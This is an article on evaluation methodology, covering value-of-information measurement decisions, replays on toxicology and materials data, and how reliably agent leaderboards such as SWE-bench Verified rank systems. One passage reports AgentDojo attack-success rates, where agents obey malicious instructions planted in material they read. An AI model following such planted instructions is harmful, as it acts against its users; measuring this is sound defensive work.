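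Of the chemist's 100 compounds, the evidence settled the 50 in group A, which were all safe. Group B had 6 unsafe compounds out of 30, and group C had 15 out of 20. Suppose test X would identify the unsafe compounds in group B, and test Y those in group C. Each test costs 0.5 per compound, on a scale where dropping a safe compound costs 1. Testing all of group B then costs 15, and testing all of group C costs 10.

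| Budget | Best purchase | Settled share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 50% |
| 10 | Y | 70% |
| 15 | X | 80% |
| 25 | X and Y | 100% |

The completion cost is 15 for a settled share of 80%, and 25 for all of them.

The audit tool from E-zClap takes a table of results, with one column per probe, and a price for each probe. It draws this kind of curve and recommends which probe to run next. Someone therefore has to run every probe on a sample before the tool can recommend which to run on the rest. The curve also needs checking on fresh candidates, because a meaningless column, like the serial number earlier, would make it rise too.

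### Whether a measurement is worth its price

The chemist should buy test X and drop group C untested, even though X and Y each settle two compounds per unit of cost. With the earlier 10-to-1 losses, her best choice without more tests is to drop both groups, which throws away 24 safe compounds in B and 5 in C. Test X costs 15 and avoids the loss of 24, so it is worth buying. Test Y would cost 10 and avoid the loss of only 5, so settling the last 20 compounds isn't worth the cost.

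Decision theorists call this saving the value of information. Ronald Howard proposed the idea in 1966, and *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) gives his definition as the expected gain from seeing an experiment's outcome before deciding. Mansouri and Arai write the value of one more probe $q$ as a fall in the smallest achievable average loss, $R$:

$$\text{EVI}(q \mid U) = R(E_U) - R(E_{U \cup \{q\}})$$

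For test X this is 24 over 100 compounds, or 0.24 per compound, which exceeds the price of 0.15. The same comparison can be used to decide when to stop. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) says that a trial should stop sampling once the expected value of the next patients' data falls below the cost of enrolling them. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the comparison to companies trying out AI. It notes that a shadow run, in which nobody acts on the system's output, reveals errors but not business value. Such a run is therefore worth nothing as a way of learning about business value.

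The statistician Dennis Lindley had proposed a different measure in 1956, for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. It is the amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a compound has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a test will move that to 10% or 30% with equal probability. By Lindley's measure, the test provides about 0.05 bits of information. But if keeping an unsafe compound is as bad as rejecting a safe one, the chemist will keep the compound whatever the result, so the test has no value for her decision.

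*A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) points out that the value and the cost have to be in the same units, which is difficult in practice. The completion curve avoids this problem by counting settled decisions instead of losses, but that also means it can't show that the chemist should stop after X.

### Picking the next probe

Twenty probes allow over a million selections, so Mansouri and Arai use a greedy rule that adds one probe at a time. It relies on the linear model described earlier, in which $r_\star$ is the part of the deployment response that the benchmark misses and $g$ is its length. If $q_\perp$ is the part of a probe $q$ that lies outside what the benchmark already measures, then adding the probe reduces $g^2$ by

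$$\Delta(q) = \frac{\langle r_\star, q_\perp \rangle^2}{\lVert q_\perp \rVert^2}$$

The rule selects the probe with the largest $\Delta(q)$ per unit of cost. Suppose the benchmark measures $b$, and the deployment response is $b + 0.6h + 0.3m$. The missing part is $(0, 0.6, 0.3)$, so $g^2 = 0.45$ and $g \approx 0.67$.

| Probe | Price | $\Delta$ | $\Delta$ per unit of price | $g$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
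| Measure $b$ again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Measure $h$ | 4 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Measure $m$ | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The rule picks $m$ first. With a budget of 4.5, the evaluator can then measure $h$ as well, and nothing is missing. With a budget of 4, the remaining 3.5 is too little for $h$. Consider a candidate with an exact benchmark prediction of 1.4, a threshold of 1.0 and $R = 1$, where $R$ is the allowance for unmeasured variation, not the loss. After measuring only $m$, the evaluator must allow for a response anywhere from 0.8 to 2.0. Spending the whole budget on $h$ instead would have narrowed the range to 1.1–1.7, which is entirely above the threshold, and settled the action.

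The formula also has no term for noise. A probe that measures $b + 0.1h$ is nearly a repeat of the benchmark, but it gets the same $\Delta$ as measuring $h$ directly, since one can subtract $b$ and multiply by ten. The multiplication also magnifies errors, so a reading that is off by 0.05 gives an $h$ that is off by 0.5. If the near-repeat is cheap, the rule will favor it despite this larger error.

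Outside the linear model, a greedy rule can miss measurements that are useful only in combination. Suppose a patch is written for version 1 or 2 of a library, the server runs version 1 or 2, and the patch fails if the versions differ. If all four combinations are equally common, learning only one of the versions doesn't help the maintainer decide whether to merge. A rule that considers one measurement at a time finds no gain from either and stops, although the two together settle every case. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe this problem and a condition under which greedy choice is safe. If measurements have diminishing returns in a precise sense, greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. The two version checks break this condition because the second is worth more after the first.

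The survey covers active feature acquisition, which decides case by case what to measure next and when to stop, much as a doctor orders tests for one patient. It is closer to completion than active learning is, because active learning chooses the examples whose labels would most improve a model. An active learner improving a formation-energy model would select materials that are difficult for the model and request their formation energies. This would improve the model's predictions and reduce the benchmark error $\delta$, but someone who needs band gaps would still have no measurement of them.

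Feature acquisition methods can also choose a different test for each candidate. Aronsson and colleagues give the example of a feature that shows which one of many other features matters in a given case. In Mansouri and Arai's probe-selection tests, every candidate gets the same probe, which can require more testing than necessary.

### Two replays on finished data

To test how completion affects real decisions, Mansouri and Arai ran held-out replays, in which they fixed a decision rule on part of an existing dataset and applied it to the rest. They compared a benchmark-only policy with one called "certify-then-acquire". The benchmark-only policy takes whichever action was more common among calibration candidates with similar evidence. Certify-then-acquire decides immediately only when those calibration candidates all share the same action, and measures the deployment response of every other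 candidate.

For Tox21, they randomly split the compounds in half 100 times, keeping the audit's evidence and action. A compound got an immediate decision only if it had the 50 unanimous calibration cases mentioned earlier. For JARVIS, they made 50 splits for each of 15 models. They grouped each material with every calibration material whose predicted formation energy differed from its own by no more than the model's average error. A material got an immediate decision only if the band gaps in its group were all above 1.0 electronvolt or all at or below it.

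| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| False decisions, benchmark only | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| False decisions, certify-then-acquire | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Candidates decided at once | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Break-even price of a measurement, as a share of the cost of a false decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The break-even price comes from a short calculation. Let a false decision cost 1 and a measurement cost $\lambda$. Benchmark-only costs $E_b$, its number of false decisions. Certify-then-acquire costs $E_c + \lambda A$, where $A$ is the number of candidates it measures. It is cheaper when

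$$\lambda < \frac{E_b - E_c}{A}$$

For JARVIS this is $(20.3 - 0.128)/97.54$, or 20.7%. For Tox21 it is $(1.19 - 0.027)/99.34$, or 1.17%, and rounding could explain the difference from the reported 1.18%. If a false decision costs $10,000, certify-then-acquire beats benchmark-only as long as a measurement costs less than $2,070 for JARVIS or $118 for Tox21.

Mansouri and Arai extend the formula to unequal losses by weighting false positives and false negatives separately. They appear to keep the benchmark-only decisions fixed when the weights change. A sensible user would change those decisions as the losses changed, as the chemist did with group B, so the extended formula can make the benchmark-only policy look worse than it has to be.

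### Most of the gain comes from measuring the answer

In these replays, measuring a candidate reveals the same label used to judge the decision, so a measured candidate can't produce a false decision. Measuring every candidate would have produced no false decisions, and certify-then-acquire sent over 97% of them for measurement, so its false decisions had to fall nearly to zero.

The method takes risks only in its immediate decisions. Dividing false decisions by immediate decisions gives an error rate of about 4% for Tox21 (0.027/0.66) and 5% for JARVIS (0.128/2.46). These are ratios of published summaries, and the Tox21 figure is especially rough because it represents about 0.6 false decisions out of 15 per split. The JARVIS rate is still far below the benchmark-only policy's 20.3%, but the Tox21 rate is more than three times that policy's 1.19%. The Tox21 compounds that the rule classed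 as safe to decide seem to have been riskier than average.

The way the replay splits the data may explain this. Suppose 100 compounds share the same assay results and two of them are active. In about one split in four, both active compounds land in the held-out half, where errors are counted. The 50 or so calibration compounds are then all inactive, so the rule labels the other 50 inactive and is wrong about two of them, or 4%, even though only 2% of the whole group is active. The truly unmixed groups in this dataset hold only about 90 compounds in total, so most of the groups that passed were probably mixed ones that passed by chance.

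Adding the option of measuring everything changes the cost comparison. The table gives the total cost per 100 candidates, in units of one false decision:

| | Price of a measurement | Benchmark only | Certify-then-acquire | Measure everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | 1% | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| JARVIS | 10% | 20.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

On the Tox21 figures, certify-then-acquire is never the cheapest of the three options. Its immediate decisions save money only if a measurement costs more than about 4% as much as a false decision, and above that price it is cheaper not to measure at all. For JARVIS, it is the cheapest option when a measurement costs between about 5% and 20.7% as much as a false decision, but it saves at most 2% compared with measuring everything.

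A policy based on the value of information could do better because it wouldn't require unanimity. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a group is worth measuring when its share of exceptions is higher than the cost of a measurement as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If that fraction is 1%, a toxicologist would test the Tox21 groups in which more than 1% of compounds are active and accept the rest as inactive. Mansouri and Arai didn't test such a policy in their replays, though their loss formulas allow for it.

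### Choosing a different model

In all 50 JARVIS splits, the model with the lowest formation-energy error was not the one that did best under certify-then-acquire. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated criteria would pick different models out of 15 about 93% of the time, and the 50 splits all reuse the same materials and models. Changing models would also usually avoid only a few measurements in every hundred, since a similar grouping rule in the earlier audit settled between 1.3% and 3.9% of materials for the middle half of the models.

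The reversal may even be an artefact. Mansouri and Arai describe the lowest-error entry as an "exact-MAE" model (MAE is the mean absolute error) without explaining the term. If it means the predictions match the reference values exactly, the window around each prediction has zero width and will contain almost no other materials. The most accurate model would then lose because its accuracy left the rule with too few materials to use.

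In the paper's most striking example, the lowest-error model made 613 false decisions on one split, while the certify-then-acquire workflow, with its own choice of model, made none. The 613 are about 22% of the held-out materials, roughly the error rate from always guessing that the band gap is below the threshold. The comparison also changes both the model and the information available, since the lowest-error model's decisions use formation energy alone, while the workflow measures the band gap of nearly every material. The paper calls the split "representative", but its methods section says that case studies were chosen for having the largest difference between the two models.

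### Does the rule pick useful probes?

Measuring the deployment response always settles which action to take, but it may be expensive. A more useful test of the method is whether it can find another measurement that settles many decisions.

In a simulation, three probes chosen by the greedy rule raised the settled share from 45.8% to 70.8%, compared with 59.3% for random choice and 47.8% for choosing the most uncertain or most diverse probes. The rule's predicted reductions correlated with the actual gains at 0.976. But the simulated world was linear, and the rule was given the relationship between the deployment response and the hidden properties, which a laboratory would have to estimate.

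In a more realistic test on Tox21, Mansouri and Arai let several policies choose among four other cell-stress assays to help settle SR-p53. Their policy tried each assay on calibration compounds and took the one that settled the most. It chose SR-MMP and then SR-HSE, and it beat policies based on uncertainty, diversity, similarity to the benchmark, and chance. Scrambling the SR-p53 labels during selection reduced the gain, which suggests the policy was using real information. However, the policy needed those labels to choose, and Mansouri and Arai don't compare it with a standard feature-acquisition method that also uses them.

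Adding the SR-MMP assay raised the share of held-out compounds settled from 0.66% to 5.64%, and adding SR-HSE as well raised it only to 6.58%. Running SR-MMP on 100 compounds therefore saves about five SR-p53 tests, so it saves money only if it costs less than about a twentieth as much as SR-p53. SR-HSE would have to cost less than a hundredth as much.

The best result comes from a locked replay on JARVIS, in which one added probe decided 72.0% of held-out cases with 0.54% false decisions. The policies that favoured uncertainty or similarity to the benchmark decided 15.1% with 3.69% false decisions. In a locked replay, the program saves its choice of probe and its decisions before scoring them against the held-out labels, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

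The replay offered an easy choice between two probes. One was a real band-gap calculation by another method, MBJ, whose results correlate at 0.98 with the band gap that defined the action. The other was synthetic, made by adding random noise to the formation energy, which the evaluator already had. Anyone who wanted to know a material's band gap would have picked the first. Mansouri and Arai say they meant the replay to validate the method, and they don't claim that MBJ is the right measurement to acquire.

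The test was also small, because only 187 materials had all the necessary data. Each split held out about 56 of them. The rule sorted the other 131 into 64 cells and accepted a cell with as few as three members if they were unanimous. By the formula used earlier for 50 unanimous compounds, three unanimous members rule out only exception rates above 63%. This may be why about a quarter of the decisions made with the synthetic probe were wrong (3.69/15.1). With MBJ, under 1% were wrong, because MBJ is a second calculation of nearly the same quantity and there are few exceptions to miss.

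A companion test on the same 187 materials added prices and four more synthetic probes. The rule that maximised the estimated gain per unit of cost selected a cheap probe aligned with the missing information in 92.0% of splits, while the policy that favoured similarity to the benchmark selected a cheap copy of the formation energy. Mansouri and Arai set the costs and the noise themselves, so the test shows that the rule responds to prices as intended, but not how much money it would save a laboratory.

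### Testing it on unmeasured candidates

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests of laboratories in which an algorithm chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Some of these tests are replays, in which the algorithm chooses among experiments that someone has already done and receives the recorded results. Replays are popular because they are fast and cheap, but the algorithm can't try anything new, and the recorded results include the noise of the original measurements. New physical experiments are the most informative kind of test, and some projects run both. *SPARC* (2026) tests a method for materials discovery on eight published datasets and then in a live search for catalysts, with independent measurements to check the results.

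A live test of completion would start with compounds that nobody has measured. The laboratory would commit to an action, a decision rule and a list of probes with real prices, including the price of failed tests. It would then need to measure a random sample of the compounds it had decided on immediately, because only those decisions can go wrong unnoticed. It should also compare the total cost with the cost of measuring every compound.

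An easier step in this direction would be to apply Mansouri and Arai's rule to the test set from the original Tox21 contest. According to *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, many of its 647 compounds have no close structural relatives in the training data, whereas Mansouri and Arai's random splits could put close relatives in both halves. The result would show whether agreement within a group carries over to unfamiliar chemistry.

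But the contest's test set is far too small to check the immediate decisions. Bounding their error rate at 1% would again take 299 cases without an error. At the rates in the replays, a laboratory would have to screen about 12,000 materials or 45,000 compounds to get that many immediate decisions.

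## Which comparisons agent leaderboards settle

So far the candidates have mostly been compounds, crystals and patches, but with language-model agents the choice is usually between systems, and the usual evidence is a leaderboard. An agent is a model that works in steps, for example by reading files, running commands and editing code until it has fixed a bug. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) sets out a procedure for checking whether a leaderboard shows that one system is better than another, and finds that the evidence is seldom good enough to tell the top coding agents apart.

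### A row ranks a whole configuration

A model can't edit a file without a scaffold, which is software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test records, defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. Huang also includes the tools, prompts, stopping rule, budget, and verifier, which decides whether the agent succeeded, in what a leaderboard row ranks.

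An agent's scaffold can affect its score by more than the gaps between submissions on a leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty submissions are within 8.8 points of each other. Scaffolds may not explain the whole range, because different teams made the submissions at different times, and one team's three submissions with this model solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. A buyer also cannot correct for scaffolds by subtracting a fixed amount for each one, because one scaffold did better than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o.

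The hosting service can also affect a model's score. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ran one open-weight model through two hosting services, and it scored 26.12 out of 100 on one and 62.25 on the other. Some tasks sent thirteen images in one request, but the first service accepted only four.

### What the score estimates

Huang borrows the statistical term "estimand" for the exact quantity a score is meant to estimate. The same runs can serve several estimands. Suppose a benchmark takes 80 problems from one project and 20 from another:

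| | Project 1 | Project 2 | All 100 problems | Projects weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 71% | 65% |

A is ahead on the released mix, and B is ahead if both projects matter equally. In general, the score for agent $a$ on a target mix is

$$\hat\psi(a) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\hat p_{a,x}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the weight the target gives to task group $x$, and $\hat p_{a,x}$ is the agent's success rate in that group. A's lead disappears once the weight on project 1 falls from 80% to 75%. Huang computes this distance for real pairs, to show how small a change in the task mix would erase a lead.

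The quantity a leaderboard estimates also depends on who judges success and how much the agent may spend. Success as scored by human experts is a different quantity from success as scored by an automatic judge, and both differ from success minus cost.

### Five verdicts on a pair

Huang's procedure takes two systems and goes through these steps:

1. State the target, meaning the mix of tasks, the source of the success labels, and the practical margin, which is the smallest gap worth acting on. Huang uses 2 percentage points where nobody has supplied a better figure.
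2. Check common support, meaning that both systems have results on every kind of task in the target. If one of them doesn't, the pair is *unsupported*.
3. If expert labels and automatic labels both exist, compare them. If they pick different winners, the pair is *verifier-sensitive*.
4. Estimate the gap on the target, with a 95% interval. If the interval includes zero, or the gap is smaller than the margin, the pair is *underpowered*.
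5. Compare the result with the released mix. If the target reverses the displayed order, or clearly moves the gap by more than the margin, the pair is *target-sensitive*. Otherwise it is *stable*.

A pair that fails several checks gets the label of the first one it fails, and the record keeps the others.

Huang's running example compares two SWE-bench Verified submissions. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, one of two submissions tied at 0.792, solved 396 problems. The runner-up, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, solved 394 and scored 0.788. The target gives equal weight to each of the benchmark's 12 software projects. Both systems attempted problems from every project, so the pair is supported. Both have labels only from the benchmark's own tests, so there are no label sources to compare. With equal weights, Live-SWE-agent scores 0.768 and TRAE scores 0.780. TRAE's 1.2-point lead is smaller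 than the 2-point margin, so the pair is underpowered whatever its interval.

"Underpowered" is a poor name for this, because it suggests that more data would help. If TRAE is 1.2 points better, a larger benchmark would only make us surer of a gap that is too small to count. Huang acknowledges this, but the single label still covers two situations that a buyer should treat differently. A buyer can choose on price between two systems known to be within 2 points of each other, but not between two that might be 8 points apart. A report should therefore print the interval next to the label.

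The 2-point margin is also lenient because it applies only to the estimated gap. A gap of 2.5 points with an interval from 0.3 to 4.7 counts as a win, although the true gap may well be under 2. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build the margin into the test, so they would declare a winner only if roughly the whole interval lay above 2.

Huang tested the labelling procedure on simulated pairs whose correct label was known, with 300 trials for each label. The procedure gave the correct label between 95.7% and 100% of the time. A cruder version, which labelled a pair target-sensitive whenever the estimated gap moved far enough, mislabelled 47 of the 300 stable pairs. Each simulation had only two systems and four groups of tasks, and Huang built each to have one clear problem, so these results mainly confirm that the procedure works as described.

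### The top of SWE-bench Verified

The ten highest submissions on SWE-bench Verified form 45 pairs. With equal project weights, Huang finds 5 stable, 1 target-sensitive and 39 underpowered.

Even the count of five resolved pairs may be too high. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true gap, so if all ten agents were equally good, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Huang also computed simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all 45 contain their true gaps 95% of the time, and found that none of the pairs is resolved.

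Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice to weight the 12 open-source projects equally. A small project's few problems then count as much as a large project's many, and the interval around each leader's score is about 14 points wide, twice as wide as it would be for a plain average over the 500 problems. Equal weighting also doesn't match the mix of work at most companies.

The leaders are also hard to separate on the released mix. Liu and colleagues compared each submission in the top thirty with the next one down and couldn't separate any of the 29 pairs. The top ten all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 can help rank them. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The test can therefore detect differences that are large enough for the number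 of problems.

A buyer can sometimes choose between two agents even when the pair is unresolved. If the agents cost the same and the company uses neither yet, it may as well take the one with the higher score, since the score is at least weak evidence in its favor. A company that already uses the lower-scoring agent would have to pay to switch, so it needs to know that the gap is large enough to justify the expense. The margin should be based on costs like these, and Huang's 2 points is a placeholder.

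### Groups instead of ranks

A leaderboard can avoid printing an order for its top entries when its results can't establish one. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, propose publishing rank intervals and tiers next to the raw ranks. For SWE-bench Verified, they 5,000 times drew a random sample of 268 problems from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries in their snapshot on that sample. An entry's rank interval covers the middle 80% of its ranks across these samples.

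The top two entries have rank intervals from 1 to 6. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%, so a buyer who picks the top entry is only slightly more likely to get the best system than one who picks the third. A tier is a group of entries whose intervals all include a common rank, and the top tier has 13 entries.

The top score is also probably too high, because the entry that comes first has usually had some luck. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess at 0.9 points, which would lower the leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Of 14 benchmarks, 12 had several systems in the top tier and two had a single leader.

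The size of a tier depends heavily on how one draws it. With 99% intervals instead of 80%, the top tier of SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 29. Liu and colleagues started a new tier whenever an entry was distinguishable from the leader of the current one. This gave a top tier of 8 entries, or 19 after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Tiers can also hide real differences. System A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A clearly beats C. Stenstrom and colleagues tested eleven systems and, after adjusting for multiple comparisons, merged the top nine into one group. Scores in that group ranged from 68.27 to 88.34, so anyone who treated the nine as interchangeable could choose a system that scored 20 points below the best. For at least 27 of the group's 36 pairs, the unadjusted 95% interval for the difference in scores excludes zero.

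Reporting a rank interval for each system avoids the problem. In Neuhof and Benjamini's version, a system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems shown to be better than it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number shown to be worse. If two of ten systems are shown to be better than a given one and three are shown to be worse, its rank interval is 3 to 7.

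The width of these intervals also depends on what is being estimated. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When they treated every combination of question and prompt wording as a separate observation, each model got a distinct rank. When they treated the subjects as the sample, several intervals overlapped. The first analysis supports conclusions only about those questions and prompts, while the second estimates how the models would rank on new subjects, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

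### Noise, scoring rules and missing measurements

A comparison between two systems can remain unsettled because of sampling noise, because people disagree about how to score the same runs, or because nobody has taken the measurement that would distinguish them. Adding test items reduces only the sampling noise. It can't show, for example, which agent's passing patches maintainers would merge.

Some of the noise comes from the agents themselves. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This happened even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choices. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the calculations by Bjarnason et al. imply that detecting a 2-point improvement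 takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Repeating runs averages out this noise, but adding new problems also reduces the noise from which 500 problems the benchmark happens to contain.

Verifiers can be noisy too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, rejudged 173 unchanged submissions, and the verdicts on ten of them switched between correct and incorrect.

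### When the scoring rule picks the winner

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 recorded attempts by four agents at tasks on websites, with success labels from human experts and from automatic judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranks first by the labels from one automatic judge, GPT-4o mini. Huang finds that this judge overstates the success rate by 7.9 points and passes 18% of the attempts that the experts marked as failures. A rule-based checker errs the other way, missing 42% of the successes. Scoring more attempts with the same judge would make its estimate of the success rate more precise but wouldn't correct its bias.

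τ²-bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Huang compared four systems on it and found all six pairwise comparisons underpowered. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raises the systems' scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. That rule might suit a programmer who can test four patches and keep one that works, but not an airline whose agent may cancel the wrong booking on its first try.

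Cost can also change the choice. On the estimated scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best of the four if a successful conversation is worth more than about $19 to a company, and o4-mini is better if it is worth somewhat less. At that threshold, a dollar of running cost counts as much as 5.14 percentage points of success. The $19 figure is very uncertain because every pairwise comparison is underpowered.

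#### The answers a claim can receive

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, offer a way to handle disputes about scoring without first deciding who is right. They fix the recorded evidence $D$, list the admissible scoring rules $\mathcal{F}$, and state a claim $q$, such as "which system wins?". They then collect every answer:

$$\mathcal{I}_q(D, \mathcal{F}) = \{\, q(V(f; D)) : f \in \mathcal{F} \,\}$$

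Here $V(f; D)$ is the result of applying rule $f$ to the evidence $D$. If the set has one member, the claim holds however one scores the runs. This idea comes from partial identification. It resembles the test for a mixed group, but varies scoring rules instead of candidates.

Qin and Tong's clearest case is AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. They include two scoring rules in their main analysis and add three disputed ones in a wider review.

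| Scoring rule | Status | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Main | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All available runs | Main | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average over task suites, shared runs only | Disputed | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Only runs where the agent did the user's task | Disputed | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Worst task suite | Disputed | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

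Claude ranks first under all five rules, so a buyer who can use any of the three agents can choose Claude without deciding which rule fits. Gemini comes second under the two main rules, but GPT-4o mini beats it under two of the disputed rules. A buyer who can't use Claude therefore has to decide which rule fits. Someone who would deploy the agent only on work it does well might reasonably care most about attacks in runs where it completed the task, and would then choose GPT-4o mini.

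The method depends on who draws up the list of rules. Adding a rule can make a settled claim unsettled, but not the reverse, so an analyst can create doubt by adding rules or get a firm answer by admitting only one. On SciFact, a test of scientific search, one system won under all five rules that Qin and Tong declared, but the winner varied when they tried 25 combinations of metric and cutoff. Stating the action first limits this freedom, because many of the possible rules will be irrelevant to it.

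Noise and the scoring rule can also both affect the same ranking. In another of their cases, two agents attempted 34 simulated office tasks. With partial credit, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 beat one using Claude Sonnet 4 by 36% to 22%. When only fully completed tasks counted, the Sonnet agent won by five tasks to four. One more completed task would have tied the Haiku agent with it, so the second result is weak evidence for either agent.

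### When the records are missing

All of these checks need detailed records that publishers often don't release. Qin and Tong tried to recompute a past result from the public record for each of 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection for a testing framework that the UK AI Security Institute helped to develop. They couldn't do so for 110 of them. In 47 cases they couldn't tie the result to particular source files or outputs, 35 lacked saved answers from several systems on the same questions, and 9 lacked the decisions of an automatic judge. AgentDojo was not among the 124 evaluations.

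That doesn't make the 110 evaluations bad. Inspect Evals is for running tests, not archiving old results, so the proportion may be lower for leaderboards that publish every outcome, as SWE-bench Verified does. A buyer can rerun most of these tests, but a new run uses today's model, hosting and judge, so it can't show whether an old claim was justified.

Some comparisons lack data because an agent was never run on some of the tasks. AgentRewardBench has no attempts by Llama 3.3 on VisualWebArena, one of its four groups of tasks, so Huang's procedure marks any comparison of all four agents on all four groups as unsupported. The four agents can be compared if VisualWebArena is left out, but only on a less varied set of tasks.

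The most common gap in these comparisons involves scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well nine agent benchmarks rank systems and models, using a reliability coefficient that is 1 if the observed order reflects only lasting differences and 0 if it reflects only noise. The coefficient ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone.

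The high reliability figures for systems are consistent with the results from SWE-bench Verified, because reliability depends on how much the systems being compared differ. A strong agent is easy to tell from a very weak one. Liu and colleagues computed a related coefficient for SWE-bench Verified and got 0.994 across all 134 submissions but only 0.475 across the top ten.

The figures for models are lower because a model's standing can change with the scaffold, and these benchmarks tried only two or three scaffolds each. With $t$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

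$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{t} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{s} + \dfrac{V_{\text{noise}}}{t\,s}}$$

where $V_{\text{model}}$ measures lasting differences between models, $V_{\text{task}}$ how much their standing shifts from task to task, $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ how much it shifts from scaffold to scaffold, and $V_{\text{noise}}$ the remaining noise. Take invented values of 1, 10, 1 and 3.3. Fifty tasks and two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.58. Unlimited tasks would raise that only to 0.67, because the scaffold term stays where it was. Keeping the fifty tasks and using ten scaffolds would give 0.77.

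In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because there are so few scaffolds. On the same benchmark, the paper's measure of how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

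They also find that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. A more reliable general ranking helps someone who wants a model for many kinds of agent work. A company that wants an agent for one job, and will run it in its own scaffold, still has to test the models in that scaffold on its own tasks.

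## Reporting formats for AI evaluations and the fields they contain

Publishers already have several formats for documenting evaluations, and adding Mansouri and Arai's proposed fields to one of them would be easier than persuading people to fill in another form. The formats mostly cover the evidence well. A few touch on the action, but none has a field for the share of decisions that the evidence settles.

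### Purposes, warnings and thresholds

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire of 27 questions. One is about the evaluation's purpose, and the possible answers are development, model selection, deployment and research. These purposes need different tests, because a developer wants fast, detailed feedback on errors, while someone approving a launch needs to know about rare failures that do serious harm. But these categories are too broad to identify a particular decision. For example, the sample card for ImageNet lists research and model selection, and a shop choosing a model to sort its product photographs can't tell from this whether a high score is enough.

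The warnings on the cards are more useful. The card for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, warns against using the benchmark to judge production code, because it doesn't test style, documentation or security. This warning would tell a team hoping to merge a model's patches without reading them that a HumanEval score doesn't justify doing so.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) includes a field for "out-of-scope uses", alongside fields for the goal, the audience and the limitations. This field is practical because publishers can fill it in without knowing their readers' plans, but a use that nobody thought to list will look acceptable. An entry can also be too vague to rule anything out. For BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, the out-of-scope use is "Deploying models without addressing biases". This is sound advice about deployment, but it doesn't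 specify what a BBQ score can support.

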